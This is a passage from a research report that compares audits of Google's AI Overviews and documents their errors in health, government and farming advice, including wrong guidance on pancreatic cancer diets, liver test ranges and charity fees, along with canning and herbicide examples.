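The evidence on government websites also seems to conflict. Grossman and colleagues found that summaries were less likely than ordinary results to cite government and educational institutions, but in the Pew data, government sites had a larger share of summary links than of ordinary links. The difference probably arises because the averages include different searches. Grossman and colleagues compared the two sets of links for the same query. Pew's average for ordinary links also includes searches for shops, films and login pages, where a government site would rarely appear and Google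 seldom shows a summary. Comparing links within each query better measures what happens to an agency that already ranks for a question.

Grossman and colleagues also found that websites that block Google-Extended, a control that lets sites keep their pages out of Gemini training, were less likely to appear in summaries. Google says that using the control does not affect AI Overviews. Sites that use it may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, so the finding does not show that blocking itself reduces citations. A charity that wants to keep its pages out of AI training may still want to monitor its citations after blocking Google-Extended.

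### YouTube and national health bodies

Deda's figures come from 50,807 German-language health searches that SE Ranking ran from Berlin in December 2025. The finding that attracted the most attention was that YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, was the most cited website. It received 4.43% of 465,823 citations, ahead of the public broadcaster NDR with 3.04%. Deda reports that government bodies and academic journals together received around 1%. By SE Ranking's classification, about two-thirds of citations went to websites without strong medical safeguards.

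The figure for government bodies is too low by the study's own numbers. The German government's health information portal received 6.4% of the citations that went to the ten most cited websites, or about 1.25% of all citations. Yet the study's figure for all German government institutions is only 0.39%. SE Ranking seems to have counted the portal under "trusted health information providers" instead. Counting it as a government body would raise the combined share of German and foreign government bodies from about 0.7% to about 2%, which is still small.

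Google replied that many health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, and that results from German searches do not extend to other regions, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). The German data give some support to the first point. Of the 25 most cited videos, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels, though these 25 account for less than 1% of the YouTube links. The second point is weaker now, because Zha and Chang found that YouTube was also the most cited website for health queries in the United States, ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the CDC and the World Health Organization.

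Counting citations by website also makes institutions look less prominent than they are, because a hospital's video is counted under YouTube. The most cited YouTube channel in Zha and Chang's English-language data belonged to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The eleven most cited channels also included The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel.

It is less clear that summaries lead people to more video than the rest of the results page does. Deda reports that YouTube ranked only eleventh among the ordinary results, but that ranking leaves out the videos Google displays in separate boxes. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the page and found that, in their health searches, video, social media and discussion platforms supplied 27% of first-page links and 11% of the links in summaries.

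National health bodies in smaller markets face a different problem, because English queries there return few citations to local websites. Zha and Chang measured the share of cited websites that had the searcher's own national domain. For English queries, it was 41.3% in Britain, 8.5% in Norway, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. In South Korea, local websites supplied 2.7% of citations for English queries but 36.4% for Korean ones.

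The method misses local organizations that use a general domain such as .org, so the figures for India and Nigeria may be too low. Zha and Chang also did not report the same shares for ordinary search results, which may be just as American. Even so, a Nigerian parent who searches in English is likely to get advice from foreign sources, and vaccination schedules and available medicines differ between countries. This may help explain why the summaries in the Northwestern audit scored worst on questions about global health.

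### Why one audit found 11% unsupported and another over 40%

Xu and colleagues broke their summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with the cited pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned the point in about 7% of claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. The unsupported rate for health was only about 5%, even further below Northwestern's 43% than the overall rate.

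The Northwestern team checked each paragraph or bullet point against the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every page the summary cited. Suppose a sentence about fever links to a hospital's page, but the fact is on an NHS page that the summary cites three paragraphs later. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported, and the Northwestern team would not. The Northwestern result is closer to what a reader would find by following the link beside a sentence, while the result from Xu and colleagues indicates whether the information appears anywhere in the cited pages.

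The size of the statement matters too. Northwestern's classifier judged whole sentences, and a single section of a page had to support each one. A sentence that combines facts from two pages could fail even if both facts were there. For illustration, suppose that a sentence contains three facts and that each has an independent 89% chance of support. The chance that all three have support is:

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 70%

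The same summaries can have an 11% failure rate when single facts are scored and a 30% failure rate when sentences are scored. Northwestern passes a paragraph if half of its sentences pass, which lowers the failure rate.

The audits also treated uncited statements differently. Northwestern's support rate covers the 12,175 cited statements that the team could check and leaves out about 5,000 uncited factual statements. Counting those 5,000 as unsupported would have lowered the rate from 57% to about 40% (roughly 6,900 of 17,200 statements). Xu and colleagues checked every claim they extracted, whether or not it had its own link.

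Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap. A trending search is often about an event that several news articles describe in the same words. A long personal question about symptoms has no page written for it, so the model has to adapt general advice, and the result may not match any source.

Grok's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 98 of 100 claims, a better result than Northwestern's classifier achieved. However, the reviewers worked from the passages Grok matched to each claim, so they might have missed support elsewhere that Grok had missed. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if a page backed it only in broader terms, which applied to 4.4% of claims.

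Other features of their method raise the 11% unsupported rate. They did not read pages on social media or video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Many weather summaries also failed because the forecasts on the cited pages had changed before the crawler collected them.

An example from Grossman and colleagues shows why support from a social media page may not be reassuring. On the day Jake Paul fought Anthony Joshua, but before the fight began, an AI Overview named Paul the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim. A checker that read the post could mark the claim as supported.

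An audit's result can also depend on whether it counts claims or whole summaries. In Xu and colleagues' data, 89% of claims had support, but only 42% of summaries had support for every claim. Aral and colleagues cite an earlier test of chatbots with web access on medical questions, in which even one of the best systems lacked support for about 30% of its individual claims. That rate falls between the figures from the two audits of AI Overviews. Running both audits' methods on the same health summaries would show how much of the remaining gap between them comes from the method and how much from the questions.

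### Contradictions, missing warnings and missing context

Hu and colleagues looked at 322 results pages that displayed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet. The two were inconsistent on about 33% of the pages. They gave directly opposite answers, such as conflicting advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, on only 1.8%, or about six pages. The numbers did not match on 18.7%, and the answers differed in some other way, such as how serious a risk sounded, on 11.8%.

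The researchers did not determine which box was right, so this is not an error rate for the summaries. The snippets relied more on business and shopping websites, and two reliable sources can give different ranges for something that varies from baby to baby. But a reader who sees two different answers on one page still has to choose between them, and the wrong choice about feta could expose a pregnant woman to listeria.

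Only 11% of the summaries advised the reader to consult a health professional. Many of the questions may not have needed that advice, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for which ones do. The Northwestern summaries scored high for emergency referral, but that score covered only questions where referral was relevant, so the two results don't conflict. A low rate is more worrying for questions about whether something is safe during pregnancy or for a baby. When Hu and colleagues ran a set of these in neutral, positive and negative wordings, only 13% to 21% of the summaries clearly advised consulting a professional. More reassuringly, they found no clear sign that asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" tilted the answer in that direction.

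Librarians have also tested the summaries on questions from their own work. For NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 13 volunteers each ran three questions, one about the government's 10 Year Health Plan for England, one that a clinician might ask and one that a patient might ask. They compared the answers with trusted sources and with Google's ordinary results. They found the answers usually accurate but incomplete. Answers to clinicians' questions left out details such as when a drug is unsafe and when to refer a patient to a specialist.

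The testers preferred the answers to patients' questions, which they called "often clear, accessible, and practically oriented", according to Tobitt in Press Gazette. Some gave more information than the trusted sources did. But when one tester asked what to do after a son had been in contact with someone with meningitis, the summary described diagnosis and treatment and included no advice for contacts. The test was small and its report combines results for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so it cannot provide error rates. Its main finding, that omissions are more common than false statements, matches the Northwestern scores, although people rather than a language model judged the answers in this test.

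### Comparisons with ordinary results on correctness

Recent studies comparing the correctness of generated answers and ordinary search results have mostly tested chatbots. The study closest to real use is *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (2025), which assigned people to use either Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, or ordinary Google search for eight tasks about the Australian health system. The Copilot group gave more correct answers on two tasks, naming the service that arranges aged-care assessments and working out who qualifies for a mobility allowance. There was no clear difference on the other six. The researchers' preliminary tests suggested that many other AI search tools were much more accurate than Copilot, so newer systems might do better.

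*Evaluating ChatGPT's Utility in Biologic Therapy for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2025) compared answers from ChatGPT-4o and Google search about biologic drugs for lupus. Two physicians rated ChatGPT's accuracy 5.83 on average and Google's 4.75. A table in the paper reverses the two scores, but the text repeatedly describes ChatGPT as more accurate. Similarly, the specialists in Smick and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4's answers on gynecologic cancers to Google's top-ranked pages.

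In *The Reliability Gap*, Nelson, Beauchamp and Pace (2025) searched Google for "Rosacea", asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini to list the top 20 websites about the condition, and scored the quality of the pages. Google's pages scored highest, and the paper concluded that traditional search was better and that clinicians should steer patients towards it and away from AI summaries. The evidence does not support such broad advice, because it shows that old chatbots were poor at recommending websites on one skin condition, but not that their answers were less correct.

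These studies all used small sets of questions, and none tested AI Overviews. Their results give no reason to assume that the first link is usually more accurate than the summary.

### Findings that hold across the audits

Every audit that compared individual sources found that a high ranking does not guarantee a citation. Xu and colleagues found that only 31.5% of the websites cited in a summary were among the first five results, and that 29.8% were not on the first page. In Deda's German data, 36% of cited pages were in the top ten and about a quarter were outside the top 100. Grossman and colleagues' figures imply that a summary and the ordinary results each had about nine pages, with roughly three in common. The percentages differ partly because some teams counted websites and others counted pages. In Xu and colleagues' data, the cited websites that were not on the first page were slightly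 more credible than the other cited websites.

The summaries' sources also change more from one search to the next than the ordinary results do. Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches at the same moment and compared the lists of sources on a scale where 1 means identical. The ordinary results scored 0.86 and the summaries 0.69. After trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.49. When the sources changed, the wording of the summary tended to change too. The NHS testers also noticed this instability. Zha and Chang saw no meaningful variation when they repeated their health queries, so the size of the effect may depend on the question. An agency that wants to know whether Google cites its advice on a topic would need to run many versions of the question, each several times.

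Two audits with different methods found that better sources did not reliably make summaries better supported or more accurate. Xu and colleagues, who used trending searches and rated websites as news outlets, found that the credibility of a summary's sources was largely independent of the support for its claims. The Northwestern team, which used medical questions and rated individual pages, found almost no connection between source quality and the accuracy of the answer.

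## Reported errors in health and government answers

An audit can estimate how common errors are, but its averages don't show how a particular mistake could affect a reader. The best-known individual cases come from an investigation of health answers in AI Overviews that the Guardian, a British newspaper, published at the start of January 2026. The newspaper's reporters ran health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the answers, according to Search Engine Journal.

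Charities had found several of the same errors months earlier. In March 2025, 70 British health organizations, including parts of the NHS, met online to discuss the summaries. That May, the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, completed *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which collects charities' screenshots with their explanations of each error. It presented the report to Google in July 2025 and later worked with the Guardian on its articles, according to the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. The newspaper's and the charities' reports are therefore largely one body of evidence and don't independently confirm each other.

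### Pancreatic cancer and fat

One AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the exact opposite of what it recommends. Many patients need high-fat foods, including those listed, to gain weight or stop losing it.

The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food, especially fat. Cancer can cut off the supply, so a patient may eat normally and still lose weight. The usual treatment replaces the enzymes so the patient can keep eating fat. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *Pancreatic cancer diet and you* (2026), a set of slides for patients, recommends cream cakes, biscuits and milky foods. It gives a starting dose of three enzyme capsules with a meal and two with a snack.

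This is the most dangerous of the Guardian's cases because a patient who followed the summary could become too thin and weak for cancer treatment. Nobody has publicly identified the page the advice came from. Eating less fat is sensible for many healthy people and for some people with other digestive conditions, so the model may have given that advice to the wrong patients, though this is a guess.

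### Normal ranges for liver tests

The question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" produced a list of tests in bold type, each with its numbers. British family doctors often order these tests, and patients often get the results without an explanation, so many probably search for something similar.

The British Liver Trust objected that the AI summary's normal ranges were right only for adult men, since normal values vary with sex, age and ethnicity. Three of the summary's sources were American and one was Indian. The charity said that differences in national standards could make the figures wrong by up to a factor of ten for a British reader.

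Even with the right range, patients could not tell from their results whether they have liver disease. According to the charity, some people with serious liver disease have normal results, while 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. Liver disease often causes no symptoms until a late stage, so a patient who sees that her results are within the range may skip the follow-up appointment where doctors would have found the disease.

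### A Pap test for the wrong cancer

When the Eve Appeal, a gynecologic cancer charity, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", the AI summary listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The charity's chief executive, Athena Lamnisos, told the Guardian that this was "completely wrong information".

A Pap test screens the cervix for cell changes that doctors can monitor or treat before cancer develops. The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* explains that Britain has largely replaced it with a newer test, but American doctors still use it. A woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer and a recent clear cervical screening result might wrongly conclude that she had already had the relevant test, and put off seeing a doctor.

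The same confusion has appeared in answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as Google. When the charity The Eve Appeal tested the chatbot for *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about 'red-flag' symptoms*, one answer stated that cervical screening identifies early cell changes in the vagina, which screening cannot do.

After the Guardian's article, Tom's Guide repeated the vaginal cancer search and reported in *'We work to make broad improvements'* that a summary still appeared but now drew the distinction about Pap tests correctly. The correction may not have lasted, because The Eve Appeal had received different answers, drawn from different sources, each time it repeated the search.

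### Psychosis, mania and eating disorders

Stephen Buckley, head of information at the mental health charity Mind, told the Guardian that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice". The charities' 2025 report gives the details.

People experiencing psychosis often search for phrases such as "I'm being spied on". Google's AI summary for that phrase focused on identifying the spy and taking the threat seriously. That may be good advice for someone whose former partner has put tracking software on her phone, but it could strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis. Google cannot tell from the phrase which person is searching. A summary could still mention both possibilities, as a list of ordinary results may do because it contains several pages.

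The summary on manic episodes said that mania lasts for a week. The clinical definition requires symptoms for at least a week, and an episode can last much longer. Mind feared that people who expected it to end on its own would not seek help.

Another summary recommended eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days. Mind, which describes anything under 1,200 calories a day as starvation, blamed the recommendation on the amount of poor nutrition advice online. Some popular fasting diets include very low-calorie days, but suggesting them to someone with an eating disorder can encourage the illness.

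The summary on "hearing voices" was broadly correct but recommended the wrong help. It named Voice Collective, a service only for young people, with a link that led to ChildLine, a children's helpline.

### Google's reply and the liver searches

Google first told the Guardian that many of the screenshots were incomplete. It said that the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that most AI Overviews were accurate. It later told The Independent that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" (*Google removes multiple AI health summaries*).

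The complaint about screenshots has some merit. Answers change from one search to the next, so a screenshot is often the only record, and a cropped one may omit a qualification further down. But a reader who does not press "Show more" also sees an incomplete answer. Links to reputable sources are a weaker defense, because the Northwestern audit found that cited pages often did not support the statements attached to them. The clinicians' finding may well be correct without answering the charities' objections, since each number in the liver summary could be accurate for some patients but misleading for the patient reading it.

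Google removed some summaries. By January 11, 2026, the original question about liver blood tests and the same question about "liver function tests" no longer produced summaries, according to a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed this two days later. Google declined to comment on individual removals.

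Rewording the question got around the change. The Guardian typed "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the common abbreviation for liver function test, and summaries appeared for both. Google said it was reviewing these searches. *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that later checks found these searches had also stopped producing summaries.

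Google left the disputed cancer and mental health summaries up, again saying that they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, from the British diabetes charity DRWF, reports that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removals but called the exercise "nit-picking a single search result". Her objection is hard to answer, because people can phrase a question about liver tests in hundreds of ways and her charity had found this problem only because it knew the subject.

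The timing also suggests that publicity mattered. The British Liver Trust (2026) says it found the problem in early 2025. Google received the charities' report, which included the liver example, that July. The summary still appeared when the Guardian ran the search, and it disappeared within about ten days of the newspaper's article.

### The disclaimer at the end

A February 2026 Guardian article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no disclaimer in the part of a health summary that users see first. Users had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end. There, in smaller and lighter type, Google told them that the answer was for information only, that they should consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and that "AI responses may include mistakes".

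Google did not dispute the placement or type size, but replied that the summaries often recommend medical attention in the text itself when appropriate. The Northwestern audit supports this for emergencies, where nearly all the relevant summaries recommended medical attention. For a person with chest pain, such advice is more useful than a general notice at the bottom. It would not have helped the pancreatic cancer patients, who were already under medical care and needed to know that the diet was wrong.

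Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust and makes them read more critically. Sonali Sharma of Stanford University pointed out that an answer that looks complete gives people little reason to click for more, so the people who most need the disclaimer may be least likely to reach it. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer to come first, in the same size type as the rest of the answer.

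The charities still considered the matter unresolved in late 2026. On November 2, the Patient Information Forum announced in *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* that 115 organizations had signed an open letter to Britain's minister for AI. Their requests included mandatory warnings on AI-generated health information that may contain mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a later test of the liver searches or of where the disclaimer appears. Google has since changed the model that generates the summaries, so the answers in the 2025 screenshots may no longer appear, and the summaries may now contain other mistakes.

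### An old fee on GOV.UK

In the health cases, the summaries contradicted correct guidance from charities, but in a British government case, the wrong information came from the government's own website. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), who work at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), describe the case in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. When someone asked Google "how much does it cost to set up a charity UK", the AI Overview gave a fee of £40 by post or £13 online. They give the correct fees, in force since February 1, 2026, as £124 by post and £100 online.

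The main guidance page listed the current fees. The summary took its figures from a different GOV.UK page, which nobody maintained or used but which mentioned charities. Di Tunno and Starr explain that AI search tools look for pages that match narrow requests, so they find material that human visitors never would. Google's practice of turning one question into several searches would have this effect. A rule that search should prefer government sites would not have prevented the error, because both pages were on GOV.UK.

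The corrected figures are the fees for incorporating a company, but a charity does not have to be a company. Someone starting a small local group might not need to pay either amount, so correcting the figures would still have answered only part of the question.

In *Content isn't static*, Wilson (2026) explains why old government pages stay online. She reviewed pages that carried the department's name and found that government reorganizations had often left it unclear who was responsible for them. Staff hesitated to remove pages they had not written and whose purpose they could not trace.

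Di Tunno and Starr report that the department began its clean-up by looking for pages that had gone five years without an update, had fewer than 11 views in that time, were meant to give current information, and had no owner. It found 150 such pages. Staff considered leaving them online under a banner saying they were out of date, but in earlier research they had seen people skip such banners, which is also a reason not to expect too much from a more prominent disclaimer on AI Overviews. The department instead redirected the old addresses, in some cases to a notice that the National Archives holds the content. One commenter worried that the old text could resurface if AI systems read the archive.

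GOV.UK had 700,000 pages in February 2024, so the 150 pages are about 0.02% of the site, and Di Tunno and Starr call them "a small dent". The criteria also catch only pages that almost nobody reads, so they would miss an outdated page with a few hundred visitors. The department is therefore testing a plan for some guidance in which the responsible bodies review each page at least every six months. A box on the page shows that it is up to date and when the next review is due.

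There is little evidence yet about how changes to government content affect AI answers. In reply to a comment, Di Tunno said that Microsoft's Copilot had wrongly stated that anyone letting a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher. After the department published a new page on the subject, Copilot answered that it depended on the circumstances. This single change could be chance, and the department is buying software to track its content across many AI answers. Di Tunno also warned that AI systems take figures from old press releases, which the government cannot sensibly keep rewriting.

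Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, argued that AI tools are "not the risk in themselves" and that the department should concentrate on the quality of its own pages. This is sound practical advice, since those pages are the part it controls. It does not cover every case, because Di Tunno and Starr say that AI tools also invent answers, and these have no source page for a department to correct.

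### How the errors arose

The charities' report contains other cases that did not make headlines. Together with those that did, they fall roughly into four groups. A summary may drop context that the advice depends on, combine information into a false statement, repeat an outdated source, or rely on a poor one.

| Subject | What was wrong | Most likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Liver tests | Gave everyone ranges that suit adult men | Lost context |
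| Mania | Turned "at least a week" into "a week" | Lost context |
| Radiotherapy | Described skin reactions as redness, which applies to white skin | Lost context |
| Migraine | Listed medicines unavailable in Britain | Lost context |
| Multiple sclerosis | Treated two separate diagnoses as stages of one illness | Wrong synthesis |
| Infant sleep | Reported a product partnership that The Lullaby Trust says never existed | Wrong synthesis |
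| Charity fees | Quoted old fees | Outdated source |
| Sarcoma (a rare cancer) | Suggested that an injury might promote it | Outdated source |
| Eating disorders | Recommended 500-calorie days | Poor source |
| Ginger for migraine | Presented small, old trials as support for a treatment | Poor source |
| Pancreatic cancer | Told patients to avoid food they need | Unclear |
| Vaginal cancer | Listed a cervical screening test | Unclear |

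Most of these labels are inferences from the wording of the summary. Only the civil servants traced their error to a particular page. The pancreatic and vaginal cancer cases could belong in more than one group. The Pap test error, for instance, might have come from an American page that the model summarized incorrectly, or from one that was carelessly written.

These errors arise in different ways, so they need different remedies. Better sources would help with old fees and fasting diets. They would do less for the liver ranges, since the model can take numbers from a reliable hospital page and leave out the explanation around them. They would not have prevented the claim that The Lullaby Trust, a charity that works to prevent sudden infant deaths, had a partnership with a manufacturer whose products do not follow its safe-sleep advice. The charity could find no trace of the partnership on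 either organisation's website or anywhere else online. A parent who believed the summary might have bought one of the products because they trusted the charity.

The MS Society got the error about multiple sclerosis corrected by publishing a page that answered the exact question. The error apparently came from treating "secondary progressive" MS as a stage that must follow "primary progressive" MS, although they are different diagnoses with different treatments. The charity had noticed the mistake only by chance and says it cannot afford to find and fix errors this way. A page from a less careful publisher could presumably make a correct summary wrong by the same route.

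### Whether anyone was hurt

A screenshot can prove that Google displayed an error, and an expert can explain why it was dangerous, but neither is evidence of how often the error appeared. The charities looked for mistakes in subjects they knew well and reported the bad answers, so a hundred such examples would be compatible with an error rate of 1% or 30%.

The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* describes a survey of 62 organizations from August to October 2025. An organization needed to see only one inaccuracy to count towards that half. The survey also comes closest to evidence of harm, because nearly one in ten respondents, or about six organizations, said they had evidence of users affected by misinformation in AI Overviews. The forum did not describe any of these cases, and "affected" could mean anything from confusion to a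 missed treatment.

Other accounts concern AI tools in general. Mind (2026) reports that growing numbers of people are seeking help after bad advice from AI platforms, "sometimes with serious consequences", but does not separate search summaries from chatbots. Knut Schroeder, a family doctor in Bristol who supported the November letter, says that patients who use AI for health advice may delay seeking care for serious symptoms. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) records the Guardian's findings in an international list of AI incidents and hazards. An AI system wrote the entry's description from press coverage, so the entry is not independent evidence.

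None of these reports identifies a person who was injured by following an AI Overview. This is only weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because such an injury would be very hard to trace. If a man with liver disease reads that his results are normal and cancels an appointment, his records will later show a cancelled appointment and a late diagnosis, but not what he read. He may not remember it or connect it with his illness. Google may have a log of the search but does not know what happened to him. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that such harm leaves no record outside the platform, so independent researchers cannot measure it. Some cases may emerge from Mind's commission on AI and mental health, which was collecting evidence until November 2026 and plans an interim report for January 2027.

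## University extension: farming, gardening and food-safety advice

Health charities have published some figures for the percentage of visits they have lost. No American extension service seems to have done the same, so the evidence on extension traffic comes mainly from web staff telling colleagues what to expect.

Hannah Schultes works on the web team for Iowa State University's colleges of agriculture and of liberal arts. In *Is AI Changing How People Find Content?*, she tells site owners that if their search traffic has not fallen yet, "it's coming". In a follow-up, *Measuring What Matters in the AI Search Era*, she says the change affects informational sites, such as extension pages, differently from sites that recruit students. She advises owners of informational sites to rely less on page views and more on engagement, such as downloads, newsletter sign-ups and return visits.

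Her optimism rests partly on a figure from Semrush, which sells marketing software. Semrush found that visitors from chatbots were 4.4 times as likely as visitors from search engines to do what a site wanted them to do. At that rate, about 23 chatbot visitors would replace 100 lost search visitors. But the estimates for the NHS website imply that only about one visit in 650 comes from a chatbot. If extension sites are similar, chatbot visitors would make up for a fall in search traffic of less than 1%.

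Engagement rates can also improve while a site does less good. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a page and 100 of them download a planting chart. AI summaries then draw away 400 visitors who wanted a single fact and 20 who would have downloaded the chart. The download rate rises from 10% to about 14%, but 20 fewer people have the chart. An extension service that adopts Schultes' measures would need to track the number of downloads as well as the rate.

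Iowa State's analytics software has had a separate channel for "AI assistants" since November 2025. This channel won't isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because a click on a link in an Overview normally counts as a visit from Google. But Schultes explains how site owners can look up their search traffic for the previous year, so universities could publish the missing figures.

The Extension Foundation, a nonprofit that supports extension services nationally, has studied their response to AI in general. *2026 National AI Report* (Weibe, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey sent to all 112 land-grant universities in mid-2025. Only 47 people in 29 states answered, most of them in leadership positions. Of these, 73% called their institution's leaders enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI, and 44% expected AI to improve access to programs. About half were unsure of the direction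 of their institution's AI policies.

Staff who work directly with the public were warier when the researchers met them at a national conference in February 2026. They said that checking AI-generated material took up the time AI was meant to save. They also feared that algorithms would disrupt the "human-to-human feedback loop" at the center of extension work. These views come from group activities, which can't show how many people share each worry. Most of the report is about AI tools that extension staff might use themselves, and the Foundation develops such tools.

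### Writing pages for machines to quote

The University of Georgia has gone further than most in changing how it writes. *Optimizing UGA Extension publications for modern search*, from its College of Agricultural and Environmental Sciences, tells authors to phrase headings as questions, such as "How do I control fire ants in Georgia lawns?", and to put a short, direct answer underneath. Lists, tables and definitions are also supposed to help. Web specialists call this generative engine optimization. The college acknowledges elsewhere that no formula guarantees a citation.

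The guide also advises authors to mention Georgia "early and often". It says this makes an AI assistant more likely to choose the page for people in the region, but cites no test. The advice is sensible even if that claim is wrong. A gardener in Michigan who sees "In Georgia's warm, humid summers" at the start of an answer has some warning that the dates don't apply to her.

The short answer is riskier because it is the easiest part of the page for a model to lift, and an author who keeps it short will be tempted to move the exceptions further down. The Department for Education's test is that each paragraph be safe on its own. An extension author could meet it by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number. For example, "In north Georgia, fertilize in..." is harder to misuse than a month under a heading that mentions Georgia.

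### Why the conditions matter

Much extension advice consists of numbers that hold only under stated conditions. Adjesiwor (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Replace the Human Touch in Agricultural Extension?*, gives the example of the herbicide Zidua. After spraying it, a farmer has to wait 11 months before planting grass for seed if the field has received more than 15 inches of rain or irrigation water since spraying, and 18 months if it has received less. A summary that gives only the 11-month figure could lead a farmer in a dry area to plant too early and lose the crop.

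Soil affects how much fertilizer a field needs, and crop varieties differ in when they ripen and which diseases they resist. American pesticide users are legally required to follow the label on the product they bought. Michael Flessner, an extension weed scientist, says that only one label matters, "the one on the jug". Old versions of labels remain online, and a model may retrieve one.

Vague advice can avoid many of these mistakes, but it is of little use. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts "apply fertilizer appropriately", which is how models tend to write, with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare 21 and 45 days after transplanting. Farmers need instructions this specific, but following them in the wrong field can do damage.

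### An example: canning green beans at 6,000 feet

Home-canning advice can become dangerous when a summary drops a condition. Green beans are low in acid, and spores of the bacterium that causes botulism can survive boiling and then produce toxin in the sealed jar. *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* (Weisskirch, 2026) explains that killing the spores at 212°F, the boiling point of water at sea level, would take 7 to 11 hours. A pressure canner reaches 240°F, which kills them in a practical amount of time.

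The US Department of Agriculture's *Complete Guide to Home Canning* sets a processing time of 20 minutes for pint jars of green beans and 25 minutes for quarts. The pressure depends on altitude and the type of gauge.

| Altitude (feet) | Dial gauge (pounds) | Weighted gauge (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 11 | 15 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 12 | 15 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 13 | 15 |
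| 6,001–8,000 | 14 | 15 |

The reason is that a gauge measures pressure above that of the surrounding air, while the temperature of the steam depends on the two added together. Air pressure is about 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level and 11.8 at 6,000 feet:

Sea level, gauge at 11: 11 + 14.7 = 25.7, or about 242°F

6,000 feet, gauge at 11: 11 + 11.8 = 22.8, or about 235°F

6,000 feet, gauge at 13: 13 + 11.8 = 24.8, or about 240°F

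Suppose a reader at 6,000 feet cans beans by following a summary's instruction to "process pints for 20 minutes at 11 pounds". Her canner would run at about 235°F, 5°F below the intended temperature. Food scientists commonly assume that botulism spores take ten times as long to kill when the temperature drops by 18°F, so they take almost twice as long at 235°F as at 240°F (10^(5/18) ≈ 1.9). Her 20 minutes would kill only about as many spores as 10 or 11 minutes at 240°F. The beans might still be safe, because tested processes include a safety margin, but she would have lost much of that margin without knowing. Food that contains the toxin can look, smell and taste normal.

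This example illustrates a risk, and nobody seems to have recorded an AI Overview making this mistake. An Overview that reproduced the whole table would be correct. But if the mistake occurred, an audit of citations would probably miss it, because the cited page does give 20 minutes at 11 pounds.

The CDC warns that processing depends on the food, the size of the jar and how the cook packs it, as well as on altitude. As a further precaution, it advises boiling low-acid home-canned food for 10 minutes before eating, plus a minute for each 1,000 feet of altitude above the first 1,000. This boiling destroys toxin but does not make a badly canned jar safe to keep.

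Bad canning advice was common long before AI Overviews. Weisskirch describes many people online who defend unsafe methods because their grandmothers used them and survived. A summary that sends these readers to a tested recipe would be an improvement, even if it left out something a careful reader would find in the official guide.

### Tests of chatbots on farm questions

Extension specialists have tested chatbots several times, but no published test seems to cover AI Overviews on farming, gardening or canning. The chatbot results are a poor substitute because some of the bots answered from training alone, without the retrieval step that an AI Overview uses, and because models have improved quickly.

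In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023), an agricultural expert judged 49.4% of ChatGPT's answers incorrect. For example, when asked which herbicides kill sowthistle, ChatGPT recommended two that the weed resists. Illinois Extension (2024) found that answers to common gardening questions were mixed in nearly every case. In 2024, Adjesiwor put three herbicide questions to four chatbots and marked eight of the twelve answers incorrect or mostly incorrect. For the question about the herbicide Zidua, ChatGPT gave a waiting period of four months, Gemini at least 30 days and Copilot two to four weeks. Only Norm, a chatbot made for farmers, gave the correct intervals and the rainfall condition.

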